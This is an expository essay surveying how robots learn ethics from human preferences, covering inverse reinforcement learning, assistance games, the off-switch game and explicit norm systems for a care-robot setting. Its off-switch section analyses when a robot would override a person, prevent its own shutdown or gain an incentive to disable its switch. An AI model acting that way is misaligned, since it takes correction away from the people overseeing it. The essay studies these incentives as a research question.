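# The limits of teaching robots ethics by learning human preferences

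## How a robot learns preferences from people

In robotics, preference learning means inferring what a person wants from data such as demonstrations, corrections, choices or ratings. Engineers use it because they cannot write down in advance everything a robot should aim at. They can easily specify that a glass of water should end up on the bedside table, but it is much harder to specify how close the robot may pass to a sleeping person on the way, or when it should wait. The robot instead estimates such things from what people do and acts on the estimates.

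Some researchers in machine ethics, the project of making a machine's own decisions conform to ethical standards, hope that a robot can learn ethics in the same way, while others doubt it. Their dispute depends on details of the method, so this section explains the method first.

### A care robot in a shared room

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes a robot that looks after an ailing person. The robot should give care if, and only if, the person wants it, but the person signals only occasionally whether care is welcome. The same robot might work in a shared room with a second bed, where a nurse makes rounds and visitors come and go.

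Engineers usually describe a robot's task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the robot being at the door with a full glass while the patient is awake. An action is something the robot can do, such as hand over the glass or wait. Each action leads to each possible next state with some probability. For example, handing over the glass usually puts it in the patient's hand but occasionally spills water on the blanket. The reward function assigns a number to each state or action, perhaps +1 for delivering a drink and −5 for a spill.

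Kasenberg and colleagues used a far smaller model. Its state consists of three yes-or-no facts: whether the robot gave care at the previous step, whether the patient is now giving consent, and whether he is now withdrawing it. At each step, the robot can either give care or not.

The robot tries to make its total reward as large as possible over time. Rewards that come later usually count for less, and the sum to maximise is then

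R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each action in each state. To solve an MDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total.

All of this assumes the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything from the past that matters for what happens next. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) gives the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk, where the state would contain the positions and velocities of the robot and the object. The assumption is reasonable for that task but needs more care when consent is involved. If a patient asked twenty minutes ago to be left alone, and the state includes only what he is signalling now, the robot may be unable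 to distinguish a moment when he welcomes care from one when he does not, and its policy must then treat both the same way. A designer can add the earlier request to the state, but only if she knows beforehand that it will matter.

### Working backwards from behaviour to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell set out early methods for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that many later methods fit a common template. If the care robot is to learn from the nurse, the procedure runs like this:

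1. Record behaviour. The data are trajectories, which are sequences of states the nurse was in and actions she took.
2. Assume that the behaviour is nearly optimal. The nurse acts as though she were maximising some reward function, which the robot does not know.
3. Search for that function. The designer usually gives it the form of a weighted sum, for example w₁ × (patient has water) + w₂ × (noise near the other bed) + w₃ × (minutes of the nurse's time). The robot starts with guessed weights, works out the best policy for them, and compares the result with what the nurse did. If the guess sends a rattling trolley past the second bed where the nurse went round, the weight on noise was wrong, and the robot changes it. It repeats this until the gap is small.
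4. Plan with the learned reward, including in situations the nurse never demonstrated.

The fourth step is the method's main appeal. Arora and Doshi point out that a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function often still applies or only needs extending to the new states. If staff rearrange the beds on the ward, the robot can no longer follow the nurse's old route, but it can still use what it learned about her dislike of noise. The method has worked on hard physical tasks. In the best-known case, which Arora and Doshi recount, researchers learned an expert's preferences over 24 features from his recorded helicopter flights. They then used reinforcement learning with the resulting reward to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

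Step 3 has two weaknesses. First, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Second, the search can only set weights on features that somebody has supplied. If the patient's embarrassment in front of visitors is not among them, the robot has no weight for recording how the nurse responds to it, however long it watches her. Later methods loosen this restriction by using a neural network to build the reward from richer input, but the input must still contain whatever matters.

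### Allowing for mistakes

Nobody behaves optimally all the time, and a robot that assumed so would draw absurd conclusions from one clumsy moment. Most current methods therefore use a noisy-choice model, in which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. The chance that a person takes action a in state s is proportional to exp(β × value of a). Written out in full:

P(a | s) = exp(β·Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β·Q(s, b))

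Here Q(s, a) is the value of the action, meaning the total reward to expect after taking it, and the sum runs over all the actions b that the person could have taken. The number β expresses how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows without limit she always chooses the best action. (Some texts divide by β where this formula multiplies, which reverses its meaning.)

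Suppose the nurse can carry the water by a quiet route or a quick one, and she values the quiet route one point more. With β = 1 she takes the quiet route about 73% of the time, and with β = 3 about 95%.

The robot uses the formula in reverse to infer preferences from choices. Suppose it thinks the nurse is equally likely to value the quiet route at one point more than the quick one or at one point less. After it sees her take the quiet route once, its probability that she prefers that route rises from 50% to 73% if it assumes β = 1, and to 95% if it assumes β = 3. The assumed β therefore determines how much the robot concludes from a single choice. If she took the quiet route by mistake, a robot that assumes a high β becomes nearly certain of a preference she doesn't have.

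Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved a general version of this. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood that the robot assigns to her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise erring on the low side when β is uncertain. Measuring β is better still, and they did so by asking people to give feedback according to a reward function the researchers already knew, then fitting β to the answers. They also argue against using one β for every type of feedback. Steering a robot arm through a good demonstration is harder than saying which of two motions looks better, so the same person may need a lower β for her demonstrations than for her comparisons.

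### The kinds of data

IRL originally used demonstrations, but the same formula also applies to other kinds of feedback. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, and translate every option into a robot motion that the reward function can score. For example, a person watching a robot can press its off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it translates into the motion so far followed by standing still, and leaving it alone translates into the motion the robot was about to carry out. A press is then evidence that the person prefers the first motion to the second, and the robot can use that evidence long after someone has switched it back on.

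| Kind of data | In the care room | How the robot can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The nurse guides the robot's arm through a handover | This motion is better than the others she could have shown |
| Comparison | The patient watches two handovers and picks one | The one he picked is better |
| Physical correction | The patient pushes the arm away from his face | The path, bent smoothly through the new point, is better than the paths other pushes would have produced |
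| Rating | The nurse approves or disapproves of a delivery | The delivery was better, or worse, than what she expected |
| Switching off | A visitor hits the stop button | Standing still is better than what was coming |
| Attempt | The patient reaches for the glass and his hand drops | No standard reading |

Because these readings share one formula, a robot can combine them, using each new piece of evidence to update the same set of probabilities. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies this approach to demonstrations, comparisons and switching off.

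Attempts are the exception, and Jeon and colleagues do not include them in their list. An attempt is an action that a person begins or aims at but does not complete, because they fail, are interrupted or change their mind. One could treat an attempt as a choice like any other, but the robot would first have to work out which completed action the person was choosing, and it could not tell this just from seeing a hand drop halfway.

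### Reward models trained on comparisons

Comparisons deserve a closer look, since they suit people who cannot demonstrate anything. A patient too weak to guide a robot's arm can still say which of two handovers he liked better. A reward model is a function, often a neural network, that takes in a description of a motion and puts out a number. At first its numbers are arbitrary. The person sees motions A and B and picks A. The noisy-choice formula, applied to just these two options, turns the model's numbers into a predicted chance of that answer:

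P(A over B) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

If the model gave A only a 40% chance, training adjusts the model's parameters to raise R(A) relative to R(B), which raises the predicted chance. It repeats this across all the recorded answers until they are as likely as possible under the model. Reinforcement learning then uses the model as its reward function. The procedure doesn't record why the person preferred A. Each answer also carries little information, because a comparison only ranks one whole motion above another, whereas a demonstration shows what to do at every step. Bıyık therefore has the robot pick the questions expected to be most informative, and starts with a few demonstrations where people can give them.

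### Robots that only imitate

Many current robots use imitation learning, which needs no reward. The robot learns a policy directly from recorded behaviour by predicting which action came next. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes experiments with this method on a real robot arm. In one, a simple neural network receives a camera image and the state of the arm, and outputs six small changes of position and orientation and a command for the gripper. Training brings these seven numbers closer to the recorded ones. The study also trained a much larger model, which takes language instructions as well, to match recorded actions. On the same data, the simple network moved more steadily than the large models.

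A robot trained this way may hand over a glass very well, but it does not estimate what the patient wants from the handover. If it brings the glass in slowly, it cannot tell whether slowness mattered to the person who made the recording or was accidental. Arguments about whether a learned reward function can represent ethical content apply to these robots only indirectly.

### Behaviour, preference, welfare and norm

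A person's behaviour, preferences and welfare can call for different actions from a robot, and social expectations limit how it may carry them out. Suppose a robot offers a patient a glass of water and he pushes it away. He is thirsty, but he does not want his visitor to see his hand shake, and he would like the water in ten minutes. He has also drunk nothing since the morning and needs fluids now. A robot that followed only his behaviour would take the glass away and not offer it again. One that followed his preference would come back when the visitor had left, and one that looked to his welfare would try again at once. In each case, everyone on the ward would expect the robot, like anyone else, to ask before putting a glass to his lips, however much he needs the water.

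There is good evidence that people's behaviour does not always match their preferences, even in simple tasks. Bıyık cites a study in which people preferred an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drove themselves. His own earlier work with colleagues found that people facing risk lean consistently towards caution or towards gambling, even where that serves them badly. The noisy-choice model is meant to account for the gap between behaviour and preference, but it has no separate term for a person's welfare. Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Some identify it with getting what one would want if fully informed, but even that is not the same as what a person wants when tired. The robot's estimate reflects welfare only as far as the people it learns from already act on it.

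*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, an action in a given context, provided that enough members of the community follow it (its prevalence) and enough of them demand that one another follow it (its demand). Putting milk in coffee is only a widespread preference because nobody insists that others do it, whereas standing in line to order the coffee is a norm. The definition does not require punishment, since a community might follow a norm so well that nobody ever needs punishing.

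Demand comes in degrees, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". It usually rises and falls with prevalence, but Malle and colleagues note that when a community is changing, people may keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do. This is a difficulty for a robot that learns by watching, because it can observe prevalence in what people do but can observe demand mainly when somebody objects or issues a warning. On a ward where everyone already behaves well, the robot may seldom see that happen.

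### Work that changes while it is going on

In standard IRL, a learner observes an expert performing a task. Arora and Doshi list as one advantage that the learner can use recorded data without intervening in the task. A care robot, however, can affect the behaviour it learns from. A nurse may step aside because the robot is coming, and a patient may stop asking for water because the robot was slow last time. If the robot treats behaviour that is partly a response to it as a plain expression of preference, it will get the preference wrong. A robot can also make mistakes by failing to anticipate how people will respond to it. Bıyık mentions autonomous cars that fail to change lanes because their models leave out that other drivers would slow down if the car nudged in front of them.

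A patient's goals can also change without his behavior showing it. If a visitor brings him soup, for example, he no longer wants the lunch that the robot was about to bring.

Finally, an action can have a result nobody chose, as when the glass slips or the patient's grip gives out. This affects even the mathematics of demonstrations. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice among whole trajectories, but Ghosal and colleagues object that a person cannot select a trajectory in advance when outcomes depend partly on chance. They treat the demonstration as a series of separate choices, each a response to the state the person is actually in.

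## The case for learning what people want from what they do

Robots do badly when their designers state the task slightly wrong. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its container, its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have rewarded a clean floor. Engineers who verify software by mathematical proof often find that a correct specification is harder to write than correct code. A proof cannot show that the specification is good, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to test it against.

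Ethics makes the problem much larger. For machines that act across many areas of life, Russell and colleagues write that spelling out our preferences explicitly "may not be practical". They give the example of turning an entire body of law into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. They judged even a literal version to be far beyond existing methods. It would also work badly, because lawmakers expect people to apply the law flexibly and to bring background values that a machine may lack. For example, a hospital rule against entering a patient's cubicle without permission depends on nurses knowing that they should go in if the patient has fallen. Designers who rely on written rules therefore need a great many, and the rules will still be too rigid.

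As a tentative remedy, Russell and colleagues wanted research on systems that acquire values while running, and thought that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) "may offer a viable approach". They were thinking more of very capable future systems than of care robots. Russell (2017) later reduced the proposal to three ideas: the robot's only objective is to realise human values as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what those values are, and human behaviour is the best source of information about them. For example, a robot can learn about privacy from a nurse who draws the curtain every time a patient undresses, even if she has never written down a rule about it.

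### Ethics as a hidden part of the state

Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, turned a similar idea into a decision problem. They object that robots working from logical rules cannot reason about conditions nobody encoded, or learn about ethics while they act. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), reinforcement learning researchers took an interest in ethical decisions because they already trained agents to make decisions.

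Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP in which the robot cannot see the whole state. For instance, a care robot cannot see a patient's pain, but it can see him wince. The robot keeps a probability for each possible hidden state and updates these probabilities with each observation. Abel and colleagues assume there is one true ethical utility function and make it part of the hidden state. Demonstrations, feedback and answers to questions all count as observations of it.

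One test of the model is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd problem from earlier work by Armstrong. An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and assigns each possibility a probability of 50%. It can bake one cake, worth 1 if baking is right, or kill three people, worth 3 if killing is right. A wrong choice is worth 0. The agent can also ask a companion, who always answers correctly, and there is no penalty for asking.

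| What the agent does | Value if baking is right | Value if killing is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakes at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kills at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Asks, then acts on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is best because the answer changes what the agent does next. But the same table shows that with no companion to ask, the agent would kill, since 1.5 is more than 0.5. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, so the designer has to do so through the starting probabilities and the payoffs.

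The POMDP model fixes a problem that Armstrong found. In his version, the agent maximised a mixture of candidate utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. New evidence would change the mixture, so the agent might do better by its current mixture if it avoided the evidence. In the POMDP, the true function stays the same and only the agent's estimate of it changes, so the agent cannot make its objective easier by avoiding evidence.

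The other dilemma, Burning Room, is closer to ordinary robot work. An owner sends her robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. A short route goes through the fire and may destroy the robot. A long route avoids the fire, but there is a 5% chance that the object burns before the robot arrives. The robot doesn't know whether she cares more about the object or the robot, and it loses half a point if it asks her.

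Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask whenever there is a fire. With the values they print, this holds only for some starting estimates of what the owner prefers. Ignoring discounting, the long route is worth 5.7 whatever she prefers. Asking first is worth 6 if she cares more about the object and 5.2 if she cares more about the robot. If the two are equally likely, asking is worth 5.6 on average, so the robot would do slightly better to take the long route without asking. Asking is the better choice only if the robot puts the chance that she cares more about the object above 62.5%. It is reasonable to skip a question whose answer would make little difference, but whether the robot consults anyone on an ethical matter then depends on numbers that its designer chose, and small changes in those numbers can reverse the result.

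### The assistance game

In both dilemmas the person only answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes her a player with her own strategy. The paper starts from two problems with plain IRL. A robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted her reward function would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. IRL also assumes that she does her task as efficiently as possible, as if no robot were there. But someone who makes her own coffee quickly does not show the robot where she keeps the spare supplies, or what to do if the pot has stood too long on the hot plate.

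In their model, now usually called an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward at each step is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. Only she knows θ, though both players know how probable each value of θ was at the start. They see each other's actions. Because they share the reward, she gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to program either as a goal. As Russell notes in *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI* (2017), the robot in an optimal solution has an incentive to ask questions first.

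A small example shows why teaching differs from doing the task well. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples.

If she considers only her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to choose this way concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5. It acts on the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own output is worth 1.00, but the robot infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own output and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that under the best joint strategy she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

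Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 randomly drawn reward functions. The simulated teacher either went straight for the highest reward or followed a path that an algorithm had chosen to be informative. The robot learned more from the informative paths on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. Designers should therefore expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach the robot. But the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which a nurse would not. The researchers accept that nobody can program a person to follow her half of a joint strategy.

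### When deferring beats acting

The same approach gives a robot a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or announce what it intends to do and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the care robot could help a patient sit up. Its estimate is that he wants this with probability 0.7, in which case the help is worth +4. Otherwise the help is worth −6, perhaps because moving hurts him. Its options are then worth:

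- Acting at once: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−6) = 1
- Switching itself off: 0
- Announcing and waiting: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 2.8

Waiting is better by 1.8, because the patient stops the robot in exactly the cases where its help would do harm. If U is the value of the action and the person always chooses correctly, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

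The first quantity in the brackets is the benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, here 2.8. The second is the harm it would risk by acting at once, here 1.8. Neither can be negative, so if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action might be good but might also be bad. A robot that is certain of its reward function gains nothing by waiting.

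The argument works only if the robot takes the patient's response as evidence of what he wants. If it modelled the response as a coin toss, unrelated to whether he wanted help, waiting would be worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the robot would do better to act without consulting him.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the patient chooses wrongly with probability e, whether or not the help is good for him. Waiting is then worth 2.8 − 4.6e, which beats acting at once as long as e is below about 39%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that he wants help, acting at once is worth 3.5 and waiting is worth 3.8 − 4.1e. Waiting is then better only if he errs less than about 7% of the time, so the robot would override a patient who errs one time in ten.

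A robot should sometimes prevent a person from switching it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. But the robot decides using its own estimate of what is good for the person it serves, and it will make the same decision whether or not its confidence in that estimate is justified. They conclude that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct, while an underconfident one will be of little use. In their simulations, underconfidence reduced the robot's usefulness more sharply when it had more actions to choose from.

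Their model also assigns no penalty to waiting. When the robot is 95% confident, waiting for an infallible patient gains only 0.3, so a robot that counted the bother of answering as more than 0.3 would stop asking. In the model, the robot learns about the reward only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if it could learn in another way, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, gather that information, and then decide for itself.

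### Finding evidence in ordinary conduct

A robot that learns only from its off switch learns slowly. Jeon and colleagues' formula treats a press of the switch, a correction or a comparison as a choice among options. They argue that people also reveal what they want through much else that they do. Someone who lines up shoes at the entrance has made an effort to arrange them, so a robot that arrives later can infer from the tidy row that it should not scatter them. If people have avoided stepping on a carpet when they could have walked across it, the robot should probably go around it too.

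The formula also helps a robot interpret instructions. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by not moving at all, but a speaker who wanted that would have told it to stay still. A robot that compares what she said with what she could have said can rule this reading out.

Jeon and colleagues even count a reward function written by an engineer as evidence of what she wants. She presumably chose it because it worked in the situations she tested, so the robot can rely on it there and remain uncertain elsewhere. For example, if a robot vacuum cleaner could not dump its dirt during testing, a reward for collecting dirt and a reward for a clean floor would have produced the same behaviour. A robot that considered both goals possible would have some reason to hesitate before dumping dirt on the carpet to collect it again.

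The kind of feedback a person chooses is also informative. If a nurse presses the stop button when she could have nudged the arm, the robot can infer that a nudge would not have been enough. The method's main weakness is that the robot usually has to guess which options she had in mind. She may have pressed the button only because it was nearer. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with the wrong model of a person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. This is a serious concession, because the approach was motivated by the problems with hand-written rewards.

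Combining different kinds of feedback can be hard in practice. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), earlier methods either needed prior information about the tasks a person might have in mind or had to run reinforcement learning to find the best motion. Both requirements are awkward to meet while a person is pushing the robot's arm.

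### An experiment with physical corrections

Robot arms have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, and when the person lets go it returns to its planned path. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, had an arm learn from the push instead. The arm scores each path as a weighted sum of features, such as its speed and its height above the table. It takes the planned path, bent smoothly by the push, as the one the person intended, and updates its weights:

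new weights = old weights + α × (features of intended path − features of planned path)

where α sets how far it moves on each correction. Suppose the feature is distance from the person, summed along the path, and it comes to 3 on the planned path and 5 on the intended one. With α = 0.1, the weight on distance rises by 0.2. The arm immediately plans the rest of its movement with the new weights, so the person can let go and it will keep further away.

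The ten participants all came from the Berkeley community and had technical backgrounds. Each used both versions of the arm, the one that learned and the one that returned to its path, and the researchers varied which came first. The arm carried a cup in all three tasks, but it tilted the cup in one, held it too high above the table in another, and passed it over a laptop in the third. Participants tried every task twice with each version. They had to correct the arm's mistake while touching the arm as little as possible.

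With the learning arm, participants used less force and spent less time pushing, and the arm's path came closer to the desired one. The F statistic, which compares the difference between conditions with the remaining variation, was 86.29 for force, 75.52 for time and 21.85 for the quality of the path, with p < 0.0001 in each case. Participants also felt that the learning arm better understood how they wanted the task done, rating it 5.10 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.70 for the other arm. But they did not find the learning arm any easier to anticipate. One participant thought that a hard enough push made the arm "fall into another mode".

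This is good evidence that a robot can use corrections during a task, but much weaker evidence about learning values. The researchers decided what the correct behaviour was and showed it to the participants beforehand, because they had no way to measure what each person privately wanted. They also gave the arm the relevant features (its speed and one other per task), so it only had to learn how much each one mattered. Bajcsy and colleagues expect that with more features, a robot would have to work out which one a person was trying to correct, probably by actively gathering information.

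Their arm could not do that. They had formulated the problem as a POMDP, like Abel and colleagues, but solving it exactly would have taken far too long for a moving arm. They therefore had the robot plan as if it would know the true objective at the next step, and replaced its range of probabilities with a single best estimate. A robot that plans this way responds quickly to correction, but it loses the incentive to seek information, which is one of the main attractions of the assistance game.

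### Socially acceptable behaviour as the target

People behave badly at times, and they disagree about what is right. In *From Social Interaction to Ethical AI*, Rolf, Crook and Steil (2018) therefore argue that robots should learn what is socially acceptable, not what is ideally ethical. Much of the debate about robot ethics concerns dilemmas on which people cannot agree. Acceptability is easier to learn because people show it all the time, by thanking, objecting or moving away. Nobody has to define dignity before a care robot can learn that patients mind having the curtain open while they wash.

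*A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) rests on the related assumption that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person's goal. The designer specifies only the task, and the method combines the policy learned for that task with one learned from human behaviour. The assumption is somewhat plausible on a ward. A nurse fetching linen and a nurse delivering lunch have different goals, but both lower their voices near a sleeping patient, and a robot could learn the habit from either.

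However, common behaviour is not always good behaviour. If most staff talk about patients in front of them as though the patients could not hear, a robot that learns from the majority will treat this as normal. Aiming for acceptable behaviour solves the problem only if somebody objects and the robot gives the objection enough weight.

A designer can make such weights easier to inspect by having the robot learn several values separately. It might have one reward function for comfort, another for privacy and another for keeping to the timetable, and combine them as

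R = w₁ × comfort + w₂ × privacy + w₃ × timetable

The robot then has to learn from demonstrations both what serves each value and how much weight people give each one when they conflict. For example, a nurse who holds up the medicine round for three minutes so that a patient can finish dressing gives the patient's privacy more weight than the delay. Staff on two wards might agree on what privacy requires and differ only in how long they will delay a round for it. A ward manager could read the weights and dispute them, which is much harder with a single learned score. But somebody still has to choose the list of values, and the robot learns little about the weights from days when the values don't conflict.

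### What supporters claim

Researchers still describe the assistance game in much the same way. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a human and a robot take turns in a shared environment to achieve the human's objective, which the robot does not know beforehand. The robot sees what the human does before it acts. Its conclusions should depend on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. For example, a patient's raised hand is strong evidence that he wants the robot to stop if he raises it only for that purpose, but much weaker evidence if he also greets visitors that way. The robot therefore needs a fairly good model of a person before it can learn much from him.

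Few supporters think that plain IRL is enough, though critics often argue against that version. A Future of Life Institute grant summary on value alignment puts a cooperative, game-theoretic extension of IRL at the core of the technical work and lists the computational limits of humans and machines as a subject of study. Supporters claim that a robot should remain uncertain about its objective and keep treating people's conduct as evidence about it, because no designer can write the objective down correctly in advance.

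This leaves room for some fixed rules. Jeon and colleagues think that designers of autonomous cars and other safety-critical systems may need to impose constraints before any learning starts. The claim also allows for people changing their minds, but the original assistance game does not, because it treats θ as fixed. It can't model a patient who wanted company in the morning and wants to be alone by the afternoon, or one whose wishes the robot has influenced.

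Supporters also haven't settled whom the robot should learn from. Jeon and colleagues call combining different people's preferences ethically an open problem. Abel and colleagues suggest that one person could do all the teaching and take responsibility for what the robot does, or that the robot could learn what each person wants and maximise some combination of those preferences. In the shared room, having one teacher would make the nurse answerable for a robot that the patient in the second bed never had a chance to teach. Combining preferences would require somebody to decide how much that patient's sleep counts against his neighbour's wish for a visitor to stay late.

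## The case for giving robots explicit norms

Most hospital wards have visiting hours that staff and patients expect visitors to keep, so nobody weighs one patient's sleep against his neighbour's wish for company each evening. Some researchers want robots to store norms like this explicitly, so that a robot can consult them when deciding what to do and people can read and change them.

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a reply to Russell and colleagues, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) argue that robots need explicit norms. They call IRL "ethically inadequate" for guiding artificial agents, and they have in mind robots that share a space with people. They criticize plain IRL and Abel and colleagues' model, not the assistance game. They accept that nobody can hand-code all of morality, and they want to keep reinforcement learning alongside the norms.

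### What people ask about an action

The main example is a woman turning the valve on a fire hydrant. To judge what she did, people need to know more than how she moved.

The woman who opens the valve affects the street, the houses, the children playing nearby and the water table. People want to know which of these effects she intended, and they judge her partly by that. Her intention can also develop as she acts, and others who know it can plan around it. In the care room, a robot that picks up a half-full glass may be about to refill it or clear it away, and the patient will respond differently depending on which he expects.

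People also ask why someone is opening a hydrant valve. She may be doing it to get water, to put out a fire and to keep people safe. A neighbour who knows about the fire can tell her that it is already out, or point to a closer hydrant. A robot with a learned reward function could report that opening the valve raised its expected total reward, but that would give the neighbour little basis for correcting it or suggesting an alternative.

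Norms also apply to the valve. If the town has restricted water use during a drought, putting out a fire or cooling children in a heat wave may conflict with the restriction. Arnold and colleagues point out that some norms work like taboos, in that what matters most is not breaking them. Others are aspirations, such as kindness to children, which a person can fulfil a little by helping a child who has fallen or far more by finding homes for hundreds of refugee families.

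Finally, people consider counterfactuals, meaning what she could have done instead and what she would have done in other circumstances. If she would have opened the hydrant without a fire, her neighbours have reason to worry that she will do it again. Supporters of the assistance game also want a robot to consider what a person would have done if she had wanted something else, so the two sides agree more here than on the other points. However, Arnold and colleagues want the robot to use counterfactuals to account for its own choices, which matters when people blame it or ask it to explain itself.

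### One norm, several actions

Two different actions can fulfil the same norm. When a patient is in pain, one nurse calls a colleague and another hurries over to hold the patient's hand. Arnold and colleagues note that an observer who looked only at behaviour would find the two actions contradictory, although both nurses are following the norm of attending to someone in pain.

Suppose a robot using the noisy-choice model sees each response half the time. It reasonably concludes that the two are equally valuable. But neither is possible if the call system is down and the robot has no hand to offer. If its reward function contains only those two actions, it then has no reason to do anything else for the patient. If somebody has supplied a feature for "someone is attending to the patient", the robot can learn through IRL to value that and look for a third way to achieve it. The example therefore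 shows that behaviour alone does not reveal the norm behind it, but not that a reward function could never represent the norm.

Arnold and colleagues' stronger argument concerns situations the robot never sees. An IRL robot does not control which behaviour it observes, and good behaviour contains few examples of what to avoid. People have norms partly so that nobody has to try everything, and a robot should not need trial and error to learn that it must not stab anyone. Showing it bad behaviour would not help, since a robot that learns from shoplifters will learn to shoplift. They also argue that some norms about the order of events cannot be captured by any reward function that depends only on the current state.

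### Preferences, norms and intentions in one number

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, object that a single reward function does not separate personal preferences from community norms. Suppose a nurse always dims the light for a patient and draws the curtain before examining him. The dim light is his preference, and if he asks for more light she should turn it up. The curtain is a norm, and other people on the ward expect her to close it even if he says he doesn't mind. A robot that learns from her will give positive weight to both practices, but the weights do not show that the patient's request is enough to change the lighting and not the curtain.

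They also object that a single reward mixes intentions with outcomes. One nurse carries a glass carefully but spills it when a visitor bumps into her. Another swings hers about and happens to spill nothing. If the robot counts only spills, it will score the careless nurse higher.

Designers can reduce the first problem by having the robot learn separate reward functions for separate values, although somebody must still decide which functions represent norms. The second objection is partly overstated, because the reward in an MDP can depend on the action itself as well as the changes it brings about, as it does in Malle, Rosen and colleagues' own notation. They say that a reward-maximising robot values actions only for those changes, so it would rate delivering news politely and bluntly the same, but a designer could give politeness a higher reward. Intentions are harder to include, because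 two nurses can make the same movements for different reasons.

The paper's better point is that a norm can guide a robot that does not know what good the norm does. A new robot can announce itself at a patient's door because the ward expects it to, before it has any evidence about how patients feel when robots enter unannounced.

### What norm competence requires

Malle and colleagues, whose 2019 definition of a norm combines prevalence with demand, also describe what a robot would need in order to use norms. It must first distinguish prescriptions, which give it a goal, from permissions, which confirm a goal it already has, and prohibitions, which stop it from pursuing one. Checking every action against every prohibition would take far too much computation, so they suggest that the robot plan mainly from the prescriptions for its current context. If somebody gives it a goal that matches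 none of those prescriptions, it can ask.

The robot must therefore recognise its context, which depends on the room, the time, the event under way, and who is present and in what role. "Be quiet" applies in a patient's room, but so does "answer the question" if the patient asks one. The robot could identify the whole context and activate the set of norms for that context, or it could activate norms one by one in response to single features, such as somebody else's phone.

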